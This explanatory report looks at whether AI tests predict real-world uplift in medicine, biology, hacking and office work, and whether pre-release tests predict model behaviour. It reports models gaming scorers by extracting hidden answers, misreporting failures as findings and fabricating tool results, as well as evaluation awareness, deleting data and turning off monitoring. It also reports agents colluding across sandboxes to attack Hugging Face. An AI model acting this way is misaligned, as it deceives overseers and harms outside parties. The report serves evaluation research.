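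*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals by members of Congress that would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licensing exam because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei runs Anthropic, which has already begun working with such evaluators. These evaluators could observe how hard a company tried to draw out a model's abilities, which a published score does not show.

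Existing laws mostly regulate the process developers follow. GovAI notes that California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act built on the companies' own frameworks. The European law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It sets no score above which a company must hold a model back, so the developer is still the first to judge what its test results mean.

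## Do test scores predict what people can do with a model?

A model's test score can be a poor guide to what people achieve with its help. In randomized trials, chatbots that could identify illnesses almost perfectly on their own did not help the public identify them, and the leading models of mid-2025 gave novices little measurable advantage in a biology laboratory. Scores can also understate a model's effect, for example when its users are skilled or when a test has become too easy to show how much better a new model is. Researchers call the difference a model makes to its users *uplift*, and measure it by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet or other usual help.

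### Chatbots and the public

Medicine is the closest comparison with licensing exams, because language models can take the same exams as doctors. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* notes that models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o pass the American medical licensing exam. A trial led by Andrew Bean and Adam Mahdi at the University of Oxford, published in February 2026, examined whether this knowledge reaches patients.

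According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, the trial had 1,298 participants in the UK and used ten medical scenarios. Each scenario described a patient's symptoms, medical history and lifestyle. Participants had to work out what was wrong and what the patient should do, such as call an ambulance or stay at home. A panel of doctors had already decided the right course of action for each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly Google.

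The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that the models identified the condition 94% of the time when the researchers typed in the full scenarios. People using the same models identified it at most 34.5% of the time, compared with 47% for the control group, according to heise online. In every group, about 43% chose the right course of action.

The chat records help explain the drop from 94% to about 34%. The models named a correct condition in 65% to 73% of the chats, so they lost 20 to 30 percentage points because of what users told them. One participant reported severe stomach pains but didn't say where they were or how often they came, and the model suggested indigestion when the answer was gallstones. The other 30 to 40 points were lost after the model had named a correct condition. Users apparently didn't recognize it as correct, perhaps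 because the model had also suggested others.

Small differences in wording could change the advice completely. Two participants had the same scenario, which described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a type of stroke: a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o said to go to the emergency room. The other did not mention how the headache had started, and GPT-4o said to rest in a dark room.

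The second chatbot had incomplete information, but Lumley (2026) points out in *Medical chatbots* that doctors learn to ask for what a patient leaves out. A multiple-choice exam cannot test this skill, because each question already contains the facts needed to answer it. The British clinical exams test it with actors playing patients, and they predicted sanctions better than the written exams did.

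The trial cannot show whether a higher-scoring model helps the public more. Lumley notes that the researchers chose these three models because the models recognized nearly every case when given all the facts. All the scores were therefore near the maximum, so the trial could not compare high scorers with low scorers, just as a medical school cannot if all its students have top grades. The trial does show that a near-perfect score does not guarantee that a model will help the public.

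### Newer evidence on medical chatbots

In the New York Times article that The Star republished, Ethan Goh, a Stanford researcher, pointed out that people may describe their own illness differently from one they have read about. OpenAI replied that it had retired the model used in the trial and that its newer models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

Follow-up questions do seem to help chatbots diagnose users. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let users lead the conversation, and the other four drew out more information. The researchers checked whether the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses included the one a doctor had given the user. On average, those four versions were about 28% more accurate than the user-led one.

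Because these users had real symptoms, the result partly answers Goh's objection. But Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the chatbot's list, while the Oxford trial measured what people concluded. Better questions from the chatbot can recover information users leave out, but may not help users who overlook a correct answer. Every participant in Breda's study used a chatbot, so it cannot show whether people would have done better with Google.

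The same study found that the chatbot's lists were more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations (odds ratio 2.56). The doctors could not ask their own questions, so this compares how well each interpreted a finished conversation. It does not show that the chatbot would do better than a doctor in a consultation.

Users account for only part of the gap between exam scores and useful advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* collected 960 responses to 60 clinician-written cases from ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies, although no patient had left anything out. The models in the Oxford trial also had trouble judging urgency, even when given the full scenario. A model can identify which disease fits a set of symptoms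 and still give bad advice about how quickly to see a doctor.

### Users with medical training

People with some medical knowledge seem to gain much more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomized trial of 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without (adjusted odds ratio 7.0, 95% confidence interval 3.8 to 14.4). In one case, a rare blood vessel disease, 85% of the students with the model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did.

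Medical students know which symptoms matter and can judge whether a suggested diagnosis fits, which may be why they benefited and the public did not. The cases also differed. Google may work well for common illnesses but poorly for rare rheumatic diseases, which would leave more room for a model to help with the rare ones.

Professional training does not fully protect users from a model's mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied 736 paired decisions by 46 physicians who assess skin conditions in their work. The model made them more accurate overall, but they relied on it even when it was wrong. They had not been told in the study invitation that some of the model's answers and citations would be incorrect. Users are therefore affected by how easily they can spot a model's errors, which its average score does not measure.

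### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

The biology tests that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra were mostly written questions and computer tasks. Models clearly help novices with such work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, with an odds ratio of 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87). On one coding task, their average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78. The exception was a long virology task, on which novices with a model scored 0.53 and those without scored 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

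*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a similar result for written plans. Non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

Carrying out such work is much harder. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research group Active Site ran with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, working on harmless tasks that stand in for making a virus. All of them had the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed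 the results did not know who had used a model.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 (not significant) |
| Same task, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (significant) |
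| Estimate for a typical task | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

Few people finished the core tasks, so the main result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling. If the AI models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The last row comes from a statistical model that the researchers fitted afterwards to combine evidence from all the tasks. It suggests a modest benefit but does not rule out zero. The result for regular attenders is weaker evidence than it looks, because leaving out people who stopped coming can make the two groups less alike.

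Even so, any effect on laboratory work seems unlikely to be as large as the fourfold effect on written tasks. Experts had also expected much more. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, and a separate panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Companies rely on similar expert judgment when they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so the size of this error matters beyond the trial.

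The participants' records suggest several reasons for the small effect. Test questions use precise technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks, and participants with a model requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos show hand techniques that text cannot teach. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

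Final success rates may understate the benefit. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 stages, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the comparison group reached the stage. The model group also completed the cell culture task about six days sooner. Someone with more than eight weeks might build on that progress and finish the tasks. In other ways, participants had it easier than an attacker would, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and models without the usual safety filters.

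The models are now several generations old. Participants did most of their work with Anthropic's Claude 4 models, Google's Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and other models of that period, and GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the study ended. GPT-6 Astra has since scored well above OpenAI's threshold on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Users have also had more practice with chatbots. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that current models could do.

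It also applies only to novices. CSIS describes work published in August 2026 in which scientists used specialized AI models to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These scientists already had the skills and equipment that the novices lacked, so the AI could help with a step that nobody in the Active Site trial was ready to attempt.

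### Hacking tests and real software

Test scores might predict real-world results better for hacking, since it takes place entirely on computers. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic considered the model so good at hacking that it initially gave access only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares the model's scores with what happened when those organizations used it.

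The scores show a large improvement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reported a significant advance on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview completed one simulation that no other model had completed, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

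However, most of the benchmarks test whether the model can exploit a known flaw, while Project Glasswing mainly used the model to find flaws. The test and the outcome therefore concern different skills, unlike in the Canadian studies of doctors, which were persuasive because they compared doctors' knowledge of drugs with their prescribing.

Across 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the organizations were searching much harder than before. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Nobody ran that comparison, so the increase does not show how much better Mythos Preview was.

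Mythos Preview's results were less impressive on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in code that several AI scanners had reportedly already searched. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. That is reasonable, but the result is also a weak test of the new model, because even a perfect tool would find few flaws if few were left.

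Other organizations were more enthusiastic. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, estimated that the newest models did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Both organizations are partners in the program, and neither used a control group.

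Some of the practical benefit may not appear in benchmark scores. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered. Suppose two models each find 20 real flaws, but one raises 80 false alarms and the other raises five. A test that counts only real flaws would give them the same score, but if each report takes an hour to check, users would spend 100 hours checking the first model's reports and 25 checking the second's.

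A new model may also take less skill to use. A person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that Mythos found more with a weak prompt than earlier models did, which lowered the barrier to entry. Testers usually try to bring out a model's best performance, so their scores may not show this change. Two models could have the same maximum score even if one of them needed an expert to reach it. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that, for now, results may still depend on how well people direct the models and check their work.

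Benchmarks that have become too easy can also hide differences between models. Some commentators thought Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, partly because both had nearly full marks on older tests. Harder tests later showed a clear gap. An early version of Mythos Preview had been close to GPT-5.5, however, so scores for one version of a model may not apply to the version people use.

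All of this evidence concerns defenders. A release gate is meant to prevent attacks, and the number of flaws companies found in their own software does not measure attacks. Finding flaws could even reduce attacks if companies fix the flaws quickly enough.

### Benchmark scores and ordinary work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research, analyzing data and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a score of 100% means the work meets the standard for a human employee. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%. Their scores on Epoch's general index of benchmarks were also close, at 166 and 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

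The index was less informative about Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied on it. In November, Kelly Hong tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The gap might be different in another workplace, since a single organization supplied the tasks and set the standard, but it shows that two models with similar benchmark scores can perform very differently on real work.

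An overall index can hide differences between models because it combines different strengths. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 overall and set a record in mathematics, but was behind on software engineering, scoring 164 to Fable's 167. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare an average score to the share of jumps that a high jumper has cleared. A figure of 85% doesn't help much in predicting the next jump unless you also know how high the bars were. They propose measuring a model's level on separate abilities, such as memory and reasoning, and comparing those levels with the demands of a job.

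Benchmarks also favor tasks whose answers are easy to grade, and real work often has no such answers. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. This conclusion was wrong, even though each step might have earned marks on a test of coding or data analysis.

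A score of 65% does not mean a model can do 65% of a job. Hong, Burnham and Bye say they would have rejected each of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision. Someone still has to find and fix the mistakes, which may take nearly as long as doing the work. But once a model is good enough, its usefulness can jump. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and staff now partly automate that work.

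METR's trials with software developers show that this benefit is hard to judge without measuring it. In 2025, METR randomly chose which of 246 tasks 16 experienced developers could do with AI tools. The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. They knew their projects very well, so the tools could help them less than they might help a newcomer.

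A follow-up in early 2026 suggested that newer tools sped developers up, but METR considered the estimate unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they did not want to work without AI. If they withheld the tasks on which AI helped most, the trial would have underestimated the benefit. This resembles the range restriction in the exam studies, except that the missing cases would be those where the tool was most useful.

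### Why scores can mislead in both directions

Many real tasks require several steps, and a model may help with only some of them. Suppose a novice has an 80% chance of completing the first of three steps, 50% for the second and 10% for the third. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4%. A model that raises the first two chances to 95% and 90% would look very helpful on a test of those two steps. But the novice's overall chance would rise only to about 9%, because most attempts would still fail at the third step.

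Suppose a later model makes no further difference to the first two steps but raises the chance of success at the third to 60%. The overall chance rises to 51%. A test of the first two steps would show no improvement, even though the novice would be about six times as likely to complete all three.

In the Oxford trial, the difficult steps were describing the patient and recognizing the right answer. In the Active Site trial, they included physical work that written questions cannot test. Medical students and professional scientists can already do more of these steps, so a model's knowledge is more likely to affect their final result. The same score can therefore overstate what a novice could do with a model and understate what an expert could do.

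Hacking has no equivalent of laboratory work, and models can increasingly carry out several steps without a person. These differences remove some of the human obstacles that made scores misleading in medicine and biology, but they also make the outcome depend more on how the model behaves.

None of these studies can estimate predictive validity as the exam studies did, with scores and later records for many thousands of doctors. The Oxford trial compared three models that all had high scores, and participants in the Active Site trial could switch between models freely. Testing whether higher-scoring models produce more uplift would require similar trials with many models, including some with low scores.

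## Do pre-release tests predict how a model behaves in use?

Pre-release tests can predict roughly how often a chatbot will commit common kinds of misbehavior, such as claiming to have finished work it has not done. OpenAI showed this in June 2026 by comparing forecasts with its models' behavior after release, the nearest AI counterpart to linking doctors' exam scores to discipline. But the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, and the method cannot detect very rare harms. Before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, several tests had shown that its models cheated and overstepped their instructions, but none had estimated the risk of such an attack.

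### Ability and propensity

A hacking test measures a model's ability to break into a system when told to. It doesn't measure propensity, which is what the model tends to do, such as whether it breaks in when nobody has asked. To measure propensity, testers give the model a realistic task with an opportunity to misbehave and count how often it does. Licensing exams have a similar limitation, because they mostly test what doctors know, while most sanctions against doctors in Britain concern how they behave.

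Propensity also varies with the situation. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the goals testers put in GPT-5's instructions strongly affected how often it deceived people. Chan points out in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* that a released model gets a much wider range of requests than testers can try, so good behavior in a test may not carry over.

A model's propensities can also distort a test of its ability. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its "time horizon". A time horizon of one hour means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person one hour. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when METR counted it as success. METR considered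 neither number a reliable measure of ability.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is taking a test. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test. They used an AI monitor to search the model's private reasoning for explicit statements that it was undergoing a safety test. They also measured what they call metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work.

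| Source of the transcripts | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Real conversations with a new final reply | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests that tempt a model to cheat | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that a model's developers or users would oppose. The copy of GPT-5.2 identified almost every test, usually from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. This shows that the model could recognize tests when asked, but not that it thought about them while it worked.

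The 26.8% figure comes mostly from one large test about sabotaging safety research, where the rate was 44%. On eight of the other 14 scheming tests, the monitor found no mention of a test. Evaluation awareness therefore varies greatly from test to test, which an average can hide.

It is also hard to tell whether awareness changes what a model does. The monitor rated metagaming as a large influence on decisions in the scheming and cheating tests and as almost no influence in real conversations. But these ratings were based on the model's reasoning, which cannot prove that the model would have acted differently without metagaming.

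Newer models mention being tested less often, at least in some experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in tests by Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it was in a safety test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautions that the model may recognize fewer tests or recognize them without showing it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* calls the second possibility "far scarier", since a lower rate would then give false reassurance.

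Recognizing a test does not always help a model pass it. In about 70% of samples from one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about what the test was measuring. A model that misjudges a test's purpose might behave worse than usual, for example because it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

### How OpenAI simulated a release

One way to avoid this problem is to test a new model on conversations that real people have already had. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, call this deployment simulation. It has five steps:

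1. Take a random sample of users' conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies with an automated audit for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Use an AI grader to count each known kind of misbehavior. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

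The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing information that could identify users. The conversations covered four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, 11 of which concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine mostly concerned dishonesty and similar faults, such as inventing search results or falsely claiming to be working in the background.

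The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. The first used OpenAI's usual safety tests, a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. These tests existed for only nine of the categories. The second assumed that each kind of misbehavior would be as common as it was with the previous model.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Across three releases and 20 categories, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The correlations in the medical studies were tiny, but they were for predictions of which doctors would get into trouble. OpenAI predicted the overall rate of each behavior across hundreds of thousands of conversations, which averages out most of the chance involved in any single case.

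The correlation of 0.91 also makes the simulation look more useful than it was. Some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others, so any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that simply reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

Predicting how rates change between models is a harder test. In the categories covered by the difficult prompts, 13 rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of them, and the difficult prompts for seven. The two methods disagreed in only five cases, so the evidence that the simulation predicts better is weaker than it first appears.

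Three of those five cases involved extremist content. None of the earlier models had failed any of the difficult prompts on extremism, so the prompts could not show a change in either direction. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times, both little better than guessing.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how uneven the simulation was. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

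| Behavior | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted that the behavior would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, and the actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

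Because of such errors, the simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but the researchers had chosen a scoring rule that heavily penalizes large errors in common behaviors, and by that rule the simulation did slightly worse on average (*p* = 0.66). It came closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A company does not know in advance which rates will change, so it cannot use the simulation only where it works best.

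Many of the largest errors may be fixable. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations, the rates still differed from those in real use. The same model wrote both sets of replies, so the simulated setting must have differed from the real one. The researchers estimate that without this mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, but they have not yet shown that the repaired method achieves this.

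### Weaknesses of the study

The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the method and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before they looked at the outcomes. Registering forecasts before seeing the outcomes protects against choosing them to fit the results. But a company deciding whether to release the model would have had only the March forecasts, which did not significantly beat either of the simpler methods.

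At first, the April forecasts significantly beat the difficult prompts. The researchers then found an error in how they had calculated the rival forecast, and correcting it weakened the result to *p* = 0.047. They say this should not count as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. They published all three versions so readers can see how much the conclusion depended on such details.

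A deeper weakness is that the same AI grader produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, as if the examiners who marked a doctor's test also decided later whether to discipline the doctor. If the grader consistently misses a subtle form of deception, the forecast and the measured rate will both be too low but still agree. User complaints or a sample graded by outsiders would be a more independent check.

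In a typical category, actual rates also varied more from week to week with a single model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions, and some may have come from changes in what people asked. The study left out business customers, software developers who connect to the models directly, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI train on their data.

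Outsiders cannot repeat the study because its conversations are private, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with the private conversations to 2.44 with WildChat. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat results correctly predicted which would misbehave more. An outside auditor could use WildChat to spot large differences between models, but would often be wrong about small ones.

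OpenAI has since used the simulation in its safety reports, but has had trouble building a record of how accurate its forecasts are. In the GPT-5.6 report, it said it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the method had changed too much since.

### Why the simulation cannot find very rare harms

A failure that occurs once in every 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. If people had 100 million conversations with the model each week, the failure would happen about ten times. Even one case could be too many if the harm is as severe as those that release gates are meant to prevent.

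Williams and colleagues audited GPT-5.4's real conversations and found no new kinds of misbehavior. They estimated that the audit would probably find any new kind that occurred in at least one of every 35,000 replies, assuming it never misses anything that appears ten times or more. In a retrospective trial, the audit of simulated conversations also found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, the model where it first appeared. That is encouraging, but it is a single example of a fairly common behavior that the researchers already knew about.

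A larger sample would help only with harms that arise in the kinds of conversation people already have. Users bring new tasks to a more capable model, and old conversations do not include those tasks. The researchers suggest sampling more conversations where misbehavior is likely, then correcting for the imbalance. They acknowledge that even this would not reveal dangers that come from entirely new abilities.

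An agent's work is also harder to replay than a chat, because an agent reads files, runs programs and changes things as it goes. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead used another model to imitate the responses of files, programs and websites. In a trial with about 120,000 coding tasks from its own staff, a third model was used to distinguish the imitations from the originals. When the imitating model had all the available aids, such as a copy of the original code, the third model was right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing. This shows that the setting looked realistic, but it doesn't establish that the forecasts were accurate.

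### Early-warning tests for scheming

Companies also use early-warning tests, which are supposed to show that a dangerous ability is approaching. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) checked whether two sets of Apollo's own early-warning tests had worked.

By May 2024, Apollo had built tests of skills it thought a model would need to scheme. Some required a model to reason about itself. In one, the model had to write an email containing a certain word, notice that a filter was blocking the word and turn off the filter. Others required it to keep track of what someone else knew, for example while organizing a party without revealing a baby's sex to the parent. In December 2024, Apollo published tests of scheming itself, in which a model discovers that its assigned goal conflicts with what its developers or users want.

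Apollo then ran all the tests on 22 models, 100 times each. If the early tests worked, there should have been a score below which no model did well on the scheming tests. Apollo tried 100 combinations of thresholds at each level of difficulty. The combinations that missed few models were often useless, because they set the threshold for scheming so high that hardly any model could reach it. Scores on the early tests also explained little of the variation in scheming scores.

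The easy versions of the tests, which gave the models plenty of hints, were somewhat useful, but the hard versions were useless or misleading. Many models scored zero on the hard versions because these required one unusual insight, such as suspecting that something was altering the model's own output. A model could therefore fail a test meant to give early warning of a dangerous ability and still have that ability. Apollo called the results "clearly insufficient" for high-stakes decisions and recommended testing the dangerous ability directly where possible.

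Part of the reason may be that the two sets of tests measured different things. The models' general ability had a correlation of 0.82 with their scores on the early tests but only 0.41 with their scores on the scheming tests. Apollo thinks the scheming tests partly measured propensity. A test of reasoning skill could not be expected to predict propensity well.

Apollo describes this as a small, informal analysis of its own tests, and better-designed tests might do better. The outcome was also measured by another laboratory test, so the results do not show whether either set of tests predicts scheming in real use.

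### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release. It gave agents running on these models hacking tasks in separate, closed environments. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of those then took part in an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

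Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents identified the attack as outside their assignment but joined anyway. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they admit were often unreliable, to read the records. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report.

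Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 probably had no solution. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed with one another. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer were also more likely to join in.

The attack took place during a test, without the safeguards that OpenAI provides for customers, and the research model carried out most of it. So it reveals little about whether the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol predicted how that model would behave with customers. It is better evidence about the risks of using models inside a company, since that use can harm outsiders before any release.

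### What the earlier tests had shown

OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.6 on July 9, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The report and METR's separate account describe several tests relevant to the attack.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What it was designed to measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hacking tests | Ability | Below the Critical level, with no complete attack on a well-protected target |
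| METR's software tasks | Ability | More cheating than any public model METR had tested in the same way |
| UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests | Ability | Attempted cheating in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5 |
| UK AI Security Institute's sabotage tests | Propensity to sabotage safety research | No confirmed sabotage without prompting |
| Apollo Research's tests | Propensity to scheme | No evidence of a substantially higher risk than with earlier models |
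| OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work | Propensity to overstep instructions | More serious misbehavior than GPT-5.5, at a low rate |

OpenAI's hacking tests were not designed to find out whether a model would attack anyone without being asked, so even a high score could not show that it would. A low score would have suggested that such an attack was unlikely to succeed. The tests also did not measure what hundreds of agents could achieve by sharing discoveries, so they may have underestimated the agents' combined danger even if they measured each agent's ability correctly.

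The sabotage and scheming tests covered harmful propensities, but different ones from what the agents showed. Hiding flaws in safety research is not much like attacking a website to improve a score. The agents also wrote openly in their private reasoning about what they were doing, so a monitor that read it could have found the attack. The tests did not clearly fail, but their reassuring results did not apply to this kind of misbehavior.

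The tendency to cheat had appeared mostly in tests meant to measure something else. The closest parallel came from the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers gave GPT-5.6 Sol an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. This event was much smaller, but in both cases a model could not solve its task and went outside the limits of the test.

OpenAI's simulation came closest to a successful forecast. OpenAI replayed its staff's coding work and found that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission or turning off monitoring. It saw an increase of about the same size when it monitored its staff's real work. But the simulation predicted how often one model would overstep in ordinary tasks, and was not designed to predict what many agents would do together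 when they had no legitimate way to succeed.

Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would start a message board on its own. A test of 100 separate agents would have about a 1% chance of finding this behavior. In a run of 30,000 agents, about three would do it, and hundreds of others might join once they found the board. The rate at which separate agents misbehave is therefore a poor guide to what the whole group will do.

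METR had been somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. It argued in June that if OpenAI could detect and report this cheating, it would probably detect more dangerous behavior too. The break-in weakens that argument, because OpenAI did not notice the suspicious activity until July 19, six days after the attack ended, and only then connected it to Hugging Face.

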